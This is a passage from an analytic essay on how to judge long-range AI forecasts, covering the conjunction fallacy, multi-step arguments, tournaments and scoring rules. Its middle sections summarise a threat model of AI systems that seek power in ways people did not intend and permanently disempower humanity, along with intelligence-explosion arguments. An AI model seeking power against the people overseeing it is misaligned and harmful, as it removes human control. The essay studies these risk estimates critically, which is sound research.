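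Rewording the question removed most of the errors. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they instead estimated how many men out of 100 were in each group, 25% made this error, and only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 ways the century might go, count those in which AI takes over AI research by 2035, and then count how many of those end with machines doing most paid work. This should keep the forecaster from rating the combined outcome as more probable than the AI takeover of research alone, but the counts could still be inaccurate.

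*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that retells the Istanbul result, invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. This count is a useful warning when the futurist asserts all the details together, but it is not an objection to a scenario offered as one possibility, with no probability attached.

### What a bold claim can gain

If probability were all that mattered, the best forecast would contain almost no information. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although the second is more likely to be right. Popper went further. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in the 1930s, he argued that scientists should look for theories that are highly informative and therefore improbable, because such theories can be tested more severely and passing those tests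 counts for more.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a theory can gain, though Popper himself refused to measure the gain as a probability. Suppose a detailed hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 10 against a vaguer rival. It gave a 90% chance to an event that then happened, and the rival gave that event 30%. The new odds are

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = \frac{3}{10}$$

The detailed hypothesis is still less likely than its rival, but two more successes of the same size would bring the odds to 27 to 10 in its favour. If the event had not happened, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 70, because that result had a probability of 10% under the detailed hypothesis and 70% under the rival.

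None of this breaks the conjunction rule. A detailed hypothesis can become more probable than a rival theory that contradicts it, but never more probable than one of its own parts. For example, "AI will take over AI research by 2035 and do most paid work by 2060" will be no more probable than "AI will do most paid work by 2060", however many tests it passes.

A successful test supports only the parts of a forecast that it tests, as Norton's example of joining claims from astronomy and economics illustrated. Suppose a theory of AI progress has a 30% chance of being true, and that if it is true, some outcome in 2060 has a 20% chance. The chance that the theory is true and the outcome occurs is then 6%. If a successful prediction in 2027 raises the theory's probability to 60%, the joint probability rises to 12%, but the 20% estimate remains untested.

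Broad scope can earn a theory support in the same way, but only if the connection it predicts appears in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation connects the observations people have made (co-explanation) from how well it would be expected to connect observations if it were true (unification). Only co-explanation is part of the explanation's fit to the evidence. For example, the theory that connected solar panels with batteries implied a 40% chance that both prices would fall steeply, while two unrelated theories together implied 25%. If both prices fall, the odds of the broad theory relative to the pair rise by a factor of 1.6. If only the price of panels falls, those odds drop by a factor of 2.5, because the broad theory implied only a 10% chance of that result (the 50% chance of a fall in panels, less the 40% for both) and the pair implied 25%.

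### The most satisfying explanation and the most likely one

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton distinguished two qualities that people confuse. He called the explanation that would give the most understanding, if true, the "loveliest", and the most probable one the "likeliest". "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory that traces dozens of unrelated events to one hidden group would explain a great deal if true, but is probably false.

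Lipton held that scientists use how much an explanation would help them understand as a guide to how likely it is. He took seriously the objection that the most satisfying explanation need not be true. One reply is that scientists who reason this way have often been right. That reply works in fields where researchers have checked many explanations, but it is much weaker for forecasts of AI in 2060, because nobody has comparable experience of which explanations of events that far ahead turn out to be true.

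Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between explanatory virtues, which indicate truth, and explanatory values, which are the properties scientists actually prize. They want researchers to prize the properties that indicate truth. A community of AI forecasters could easily come to prize theories that tie together evolution, economic growth and machine learning, without having learned whether such theories predict better.

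### Arguments in many steps

If details make a forecast less likely, it seems sensible to write them out as separate steps so that none is overlooked. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote while at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking, make plans, and accurately represent how gaining power would help those plans. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways people did not intend.

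| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek it | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
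| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his figure of about 5% in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. His result was about 1% with low estimates at every step and about 40% with high ones.

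When people multiply the probabilities of several stages, they tend to set those probabilities too low, even though the multiplication itself is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith listed the main reasons for it in his own report.

When people estimate the probability of one step in a chain, they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose six steps all depend on one background condition, such as weak international cooperation, which has a 50% chance of holding. Each step is 99% likely if the condition holds and 60% likely if it does not. Each step considered alone therefore has a probability of about 80%, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 25%, but the true probability of the whole chain is 49%. Once five steps have happened, the condition very probably holds, so a forecaster should give the sixth step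 about 96% rather than 80%.

People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so their estimate for a conclusion depends on how many steps lead to it. If a conclusion really has a 90% chance, six steps leading to it must average more than 98%. Someone who never gives a step more than 95% will give the conclusion no more than 74%.

Finally, the conclusion may come true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith accepted that this made his 5% a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two. That addition implies that if at least one of his premises is false, the chance of such a catastrophe is only 1% or 2%. Someone who put that chance at 5% would add nearly five points, roughly doubling the total.

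Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, put his own numbers into a three-step version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he got 77% and thought even that was too low because he had not allowed properly for the multi-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's own three-step version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, gave about 5%, as his six-step version had. This is only weak evidence that the six-step method hadn't misled him, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his numbers consistent. But Soares's estimates average about 92% per step over three steps, and Carlsmith's about 36%. Reluctance to write down high numbers could not plausibly explain so large a difference, and Soares too thought that they disagreed about the facts.

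The same device can make the opposite outcome look unlikely. A pessimist might list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of keeping control is 26%. Merging the steps can also mislead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that a person who estimates the conclusion directly may forget that it needs several things to happen. It seems best to make both estimates. If the direct estimate is 30% and the steps give 5%, the forecaster should look for a shared cause that links the steps or a route to the outcome that they leave out, and lower the direct estimate if there is neither.

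Carlsmith also doubted his argument because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. His percentages already account for the chance that one of his six steps is false, but not for the chance that the six steps together are the wrong way to describe what will happen. He tried to allow for this in his numbers and admitted that it was difficult.

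### Whether a coherent story is likely to be true

A forecaster's probabilities should at least obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 20% to an event and 30% to both that event and a second one happening. They should then be willing to buy, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if both events happen, and to sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the first one does. These trades leave them down $10, which they can't win back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays $100, they owe $100 on the one they sold.

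Tversky and Kahneman note that, because people often can't measure a probability objectively, theorists have treated this kind of coherence as the main test of rational belief. Probabilities are especially hard to measure for long-run forecasts. But coherence is only a minimum condition. Someone who in 2015 gave a 1% chance that computers would be able to hold a long conversation by 2025, and a 99% chance that they wouldn't, had coherent probabilities, even though such computers did exist by then.

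People also call a story coherent when its parts support each other. Agreement between witnesses is often good evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent and more reliable than chance, and the same is true of the parts of a story. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each of two witnesses will assert it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If one witness asserts it, its probability rises to about 31%. If both assert it independently, its probability rises to 64%. If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 31%, and if both are guessing at random, it stays at 10%.

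Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable one, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and each has some credibility. Which set is more probable can depend on how reliable the sources are, and we can't determine that from how well the claims fit together.

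Agreement among the parts of most long-run stories is weaker evidence than agreement among the witnesses, because one author chose all the parts to fit together. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a lawyer who fills in a guess about an unknown motive can make the case more coherent and so more persuasive, but the guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. If one writer says that chips, electricity and investment will all be sufficient for an AI boom in the 2030s, the agreement among those claims is weak evidence. It would be considerably stronger if a chip engineer, a grid planner and a banker had arrived at compatible figures without consulting each other.

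### Agreement with established knowledge

Checking Cotra's inputs against the best existing measurements came closest to catching her main error in advance, so external consistency seems a safer guide than a coherent story. But this criterion also counts against every forecast of unprecedented change, even when the forecast is true.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is an extraordinary claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, and Thorstad thinks people should give this one little credence until its advocates produce correspondingly strong evidence. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,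 has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

How much evidence that demand requires depends on how low the prior is. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 20% takes evidence about 250 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it from 10% to 20% takes evidence only a little more than twice as likely. In the podcast interview *#18 David Thorstad*, Leah Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He answered that he meant implausible, and that when someone asks why, "we're mostly back to priors". His opponents do not share his prior, so calling the claim extraordinary cannot settle the argument.

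The interviewers also reminded Thorstad that a person in 1750 would have found moon landings and the eradication of smallpox implausible. He replied that implausible things do happen, but that it is hard to tell the true claims from the false ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such claims is true, and that a careful reader accepts 90% of the true ones and only 5% of the false ones. Fewer than 2% of the claims they accept will be true. This is a good reason for caution about startling forecasts as a group, but it leaves open whether this particular forecast belongs with claims that come true so rarely.

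Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but denies that transformative AI within a few decades is as extraordinary as it seems. He has a point, because the prior depends on which period of history people compare the claim with. A sudden acceleration looks bizarre compared with the last century of fairly steady growth in rich countries, but less so compared with the last ten thousand years, since the world economy once took many centuries to double and now takes a few decades. It isn't obvious which of these two priors to use.

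A better reply offers a mechanism that people can measure. Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law rose eighteenfold. But if AI systems do the research, better AI also means more research, and the question is which effect is stronger. Economists write the growth rate of a technology as

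$$g = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by ε%. Then g changes in proportion to A raised to the power λε − β, and growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon}{\beta} > 1$$

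*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a condition of this kind. Thorstad's examples show that β is greater than zero, but an explosion is still possible as long as the whole ratio is above one.

His figures for chips even suggest a high λ/β. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only about 4.2. If growth stayed constant over that period, λ/β was about 21.5/4.2, or roughly 5. Growth in chips would then have accelerated if each 1% improvement had raised research effort by more than about 0.2%.

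This does not show that AI software will behave in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that the returns to frontier AI research are hard to estimate well. And ε could be small. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one limit on ε is how quickly the share of research tasks requiring people shrinks. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work and the rest still needed human judgement or slow physical experiments, further improvements in AI might add very little. But researchers can investigate these questions now, and the answers would matter more than anyone's sense of what is extraordinary.

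Thorstad's argument about how long the growth would last is stronger. The ratio would have to stay above one while intelligence grew by many orders of magnitude, and past technologies give little reason to expect that. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is a reply to critics like him. Its abstract calls the most extreme versions highly improbable, but calls it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. This weaker claim is more probable under the conjunction rule, since AI that improves itself a thousandfold must first improve itself tenfold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI does not improve itself. Thorstad says that weaker economic claims of this sort deserve serious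 consideration, and objections to infinite growth in 18 months do not apply to them.

AI researchers' opinions do not settle the prior either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20% probability to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. This shows that many specialists do not find the idea wildly implausible, but none of them has observed such growth.

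### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation can make a forecast more probable only through what it adds to the evidence. Let M be the proposed mechanism, F the forecast and E the facts that M is supposed to explain. If E bears on F only by way of M, the change in the forecast's probability is

$$P(F|E) - P(F) = \big[P(F|M) - P(F|\text{not } M)\big] \times \big[P(M|E) - P(M)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the mechanism matters to the forecast, and the second is how much the facts support the mechanism. If either is zero, the explanation does not support the forecast. Suppose a mechanism has a 25% chance of being real, and the forecast has a 60% chance of coming true if the mechanism is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The forecast's probability is then 30%. If some observed facts are three times as likely with the mechanism as without it, the mechanism's probability rises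 to 50%, and the forecast's rises by 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points, to 40%. If the facts are equally likely either way, the forecast's probability stays at 30%, even if the mechanism makes the future seem clearer.

Explanatory power is evidence for a forecast when the proposed mechanism makes known facts more likely than its rivals do, and the forecast event is more likely if the mechanism is real. Otherwise it only makes the forecast persuasive. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he found that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but give no evidence that it will. Such descriptions leave the second bracket at zero. A good measurement of the returns to AI research would not, because a ratio above one makes an intelligence explosion much more likely and a ratio below one nearly rules it out.

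## Whether accuracy over a few years is evidence about decades

When no measurement can settle a disagreement about the long run, the natural suggestion is to wait and see who was right. For rare catastrophes, waiting hardly helps. Suppose one forecaster gives a global catastrophe this century a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If the century ends without one, the first forecaster had given that result a 99% chance and the second had given it 90%. The odds in favour of the first are then only

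$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

to 1. Someone who began with no opinion about which forecaster was right should end the century 52% confident in the first.

Odds of 20 to 1 would be fairly strong evidence. The odds after $n$ independent questions like this one would be $1.1^n$ if none of the catastrophes happened, so the two forecasters would have to disagree in the same way about 32 of them to pass 20 to 1. If one of the 32 catastrophes did happen, the odds would drop to about 2 to 1, because that result favours the second forecaster by ten to one. There have been nowhere near 32 independent questions about the fate of the world, and nobody could compare the forecasters' scores after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

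Anyone who wants to choose between two long-range forecasters before their forecasts can be checked has to judge them on other questions, which are answered within a few years. That makes sense only if people who forecast well over a few years also tend to forecast well over decades. It should be possible to test this using old long-range forecasts.

### Why old forecasts settle so little

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found a few studies that had graded large collections of long-range forecasts, and he commissioned another, but he could conclude little from any of them. Some forecasts were vague, and even precise ones could be hard to grade. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. The graders found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15.

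The forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so nobody could measure their calibration. Most of the old exercises had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster could have earned a good record by predicting near-certainties. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. The forecasters may therefore have had little reason to be careful, and a poor record might not show how well careful people could have done.

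Very few of these studies could show what made some forecasts more accurate than others. A study can show whether the simpler or better-explained forecasts came true more often only if someone graded the forecasts on those qualities as well as recording which came true.

Tetlock's research avoided most of these faults, but nearly all of it covered short-range forecasts. People sometimes cite his 2005 book as evidence that experts' accuracy declines towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser found that the decline was smaller than he had assumed, and few longer forecasts had reached their end dates by then. Tetlock had said there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years out beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". He later checked this using a small batch of his old questions.

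### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, alongside his main study, Tetlock asked a few dozen people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses these forecasts to compare specialists in a subject with well-educated generalists.

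The forecasters judged whether countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons after at least one test explosion. In 1997 they also judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders. Tetlock chose things that change slowly to give people a reasonable chance. He wanted questions between the impossible, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and the obvious, such as whether North Korea was likelier than Iceland to build a bomb.

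In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Their measure is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
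|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast better than generalists at five years, and their lead was larger at twenty-five. Over 25 years, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average chances of 71% to 75% of becoming declared nuclear powers, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. All three became declared nuclear powers. The specialists even beat a rule that always forecast the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists over any time span.

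This is the best direct evidence that accuracy over a few years can carry over to decades, but it is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them specialists. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and time range as separate comparisons, but only three countries changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea count several times. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists kept their lead when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had also tested a bomb, but they admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

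The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everybody knows them. Building a nuclear bomb has a short list of requirements, while borders change for many different local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues think that asking a few questions could reproduce most of what the nuclear specialists did: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, strikes or aid could make it stop. If they are right, a simple explanatory theory supported forecasts over 25 years, in a field where researchers had good reason to think the theory was right.

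Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that the generalists had relied on a much broader principle, that states in a dangerous world want weapons of their own. Their forecasts partly fit this. Of the countries that the principle picks out, they gave higher chances than the specialists did to six of the eight that never tested a bomb, and lower chances to the three that did. But they also gave higher chances to the twelve remaining countries, averaging 8% against the specialists' 4%. Anyone who knew less and kept their estimates nearer the middle would have produced the same pattern, so it is hard to blame the principle.

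### What the same people thought about nuclear war

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These forecasts are closer to the catastrophes that concern people who study AI, and the longest runs to 2097.

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

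The specialists have the better score for the first 25 years because nobody used such a weapon. But the two groups almost agree over the longer periods, so knowing which group has the better record does not help anyone choose an estimate for 2097. The specialists' better score could also be due to luck. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years. If a war had come before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

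A critic can check one thing without waiting. If the risk in each year is $f$ and the years are independent, the risk over $T$ years is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

If the risk is constant, the specialists' 11% over 25 years implies about 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The other forecasters' 18% implies about 55%, well above their 42%. This mismatch doesn't prove a mistake, because these are group averages and a forecaster might expect the risk to fall. But across the whole study, the nuclear specialists' forecasts fit the constant-risk formula more closely than other people's did, and were also more accurate. This is some evidence that internal consistency goes with accuracy, although both may come from knowing the subject.

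Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth of errors and extended it. On that curve, forecasts about borders become no better than giving every question a 50% probability slightly after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still much better than that at 100 years. The curve is based on only three time ranges, so it could easily have the wrong shape, as METR's trend in AI time horizons could.

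### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more direct test with many more people. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, along with many events due much sooner. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

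By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

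Both groups were badly surprised by AI. The table shows the chance each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

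Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which is far stronger evidence than a century without a catastrophe could provide. But multiplying them is valid only if the results are independent, and all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as a single result would give odds of about 3 to 1, so the fair figure lies somewhere between the two.

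The experts lost much of this advantage on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected about half that. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group expected, and the experts were again further off. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The overall tie therefore doesn't show that the two groups deserve equal trust on every subject.

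Experts seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating it. If the error keeps going in the same direction, a reader could adjust a forecast of next year's benchmark scores upward. It is much less clear how to adjust a forecast of extinction, because faster progress could raise the risk but could also give people better tools for making AI safe.

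The Institute had hoped to use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run estimates to believe. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The views of the most accurate quarter of participants on those risks did not clearly differ from those of the least accurate quarter.

Despite this result, accuracy over three years may still be evidence about accuracy over decades. Nobody yet knows which estimates of the long-term risks were right, so the tournament has tested only whether accurate people tend to favour one answer. Luck could also have hidden a real correlation. If only a fifth of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which could easily go undetected in a study of 169 people. The next large group of questions comes due in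 2030, and the answers should make the scores less noisy.

The long-run estimates have problems of their own. A reader of the Institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought this had probably affected the tournament's participants less. The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out and suggested that those who stayed were especially open to strange conclusions.

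### Predicting other people's forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts within days. They divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. Since everyone expects the other team to look for the true answer, the best way to match its median should be to look for the true answer too.

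Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other might not produce careful forecasts. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three answers match. They could all write down zero without thinking, all use the 100 million that a quick search turns up, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and the prize is large enough, they have to do it too, which is why the method needs conscientious forecasters.

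A forecaster might also keep quiet about a valuable fact because the other team is unlikely to know it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make this rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

Their mathematical model shows both why the method can work and what it can't detect. Let $\theta$ be the true answer, and suppose each forecaster $i$ sees evidence that points to $s_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a personal error that averages zero. The forecaster wants to be close to the truth, with weight $\alpha$, and close to the others' average forecast $\bar f$, with weight $\pi$. The best forecast is then

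$$f_i = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta \mid s_i] + \pi\,E[\bar f \mid s_i]}{\alpha+\pi} = s_i$$

because $s_i$ is the forecaster's best guess of both things. So everyone reports honestly, and larger prizes make them work harder. But now suppose everybody's evidence shares an error $b$, so that $s_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$. In a large group the average forecast is $\theta + b$, and each person's distance from it is

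$$s_i - \bar f = \varepsilon_i$$

When forecasters are scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts, an error they all share doesn't lower their scores. A group can therefore score very well and still be completely wrong about the long run. In 2022, a superforecaster trying to match the others on whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would have done best to say about 2%, and one who expected the gold medal and answered accordingly would have scored badly.

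The main experiment could not have detected this problem, because everyone could look up the answers within four weeks. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people about ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate answers, a second that prizes would go to the answers closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a lottery would decide. On the main measure, the first two groups did almost equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first. The experiment shows that people try harder when they have to match good forecasters, but it only covered questions on which good forecasters have plenty of recent data. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also notes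 that predicting a panel differs slightly from the proposed method, in which teams predict each other, and asks whether it would work as well elsewhere.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower risks of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put it at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried.

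A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If the typical estimate is 1%, someone who believes 1% will predict it accurately even without understanding anyone's arguments, while someone who believes 30% will guess much too high. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess too low, but by less than one percentage point. So if errors are measured in percentage points, people with high estimates will look worse at predicting others' views, whoever is right about extinction. Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions also had no such connection with low estimates, which is a further reason for caution.

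Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this kind of score a silver standard, to use alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust it only where it helps to predict things that someone can check. It may be more useful for judging matters with no later outcome, such as which of several explanations other experts will find most informative.

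### Questions with early answers

Instead of waiting, forecasters can also look for an event in the next few years that would change people's long-run estimates. Tetlock's robot trials and AlphaGo match were signs of this kind. Most of the signs in the 2022 tournament, however, did not separate the two sides. The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed strongly about extinction but gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, so no result on those indicators could show which side was right.

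A little probability theory explains why good questions are so hard to find. Let C be the catastrophe and E the early event. Since C cannot be less probable than "C and E",

$$P(C \mid E) \le \frac{P(C)}{P(E)}$$

A sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance and the early event a 20% chance cannot consistently put the catastrophe above 5%, even if the early event happens. An event can change a sceptic's mind by much only if the sceptic thought it unlikely. The best question is therefore about an event that the worried forecaster half expects, that the sceptic does not expect, and that both agree would matter.

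| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the early event | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 16% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe before anyone knows | 10% | 1% |

If the event happens, it favours the worried forecaster by ten to one, and the two forecasters' estimates end up fairly close together. If it doesn't, it favours the sceptic by about two to one. Either result distinguishes between the two forecasters better than a century without a catastrophe would. One real tournament question is a little like this: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave it 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

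Researchers also want each question to add something new. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) counts two such questions as different if someone could know the answer to one but not the other. This test is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but it doesn't guarantee independent evidence. The questions about MATH and MMLU scores were different by this test, yet both scores came out high for much the same reason.

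Splitting a forecast into conditional parts can reveal disagreements that a single probability hides. Suppose, as Tetlock and colleagues do, that two people in 1997 each gave an 18% chance that North Korea would survive as a state and have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the state had a 20% chance of surviving but would almost certainly build a bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving but a 20% chance of then building one. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006. Both people would get the same score on the 18% forecast, even though each was right about one part and wrong about the other.

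Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more Covid deaths if a government requires masks. The forecaster may believe that masks save lives but also that governments require them only in severe outbreaks. Similarly, someone might give a higher chance of an AI catastrophe if governments pass strict laws, because governments would probably pass them after a frightening accident. To estimate the effect of a law, researchers have to ask forecasters what would happen if a government passed it immediately, with everything else as it is now.

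### Bets and Lakatosian scorecards

Even a clear result may change nobody's mind, because people can usually explain it away. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a scientific research programme as a hard core of beliefs that its members will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Such adjustments can be legitimate, as the discovery of Neptune showed. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only patch up old failures without leading to any discoveries.

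Tetlock and colleagues apply this to the argument over long-range forecasting itself. Their "Radical Skeptics" hold that small accidents send history in directions nobody could foresee, while their "Moderate Meliorists" hold that some people can predict some parts of the future for some time. Either school could explain away almost any result. Skeptics can say the nuclear specialists succeeded because they were lucky enough to get easy questions, and Meliorists can say the forecasts about borders failed because the forecasters were tired or the science was immature.

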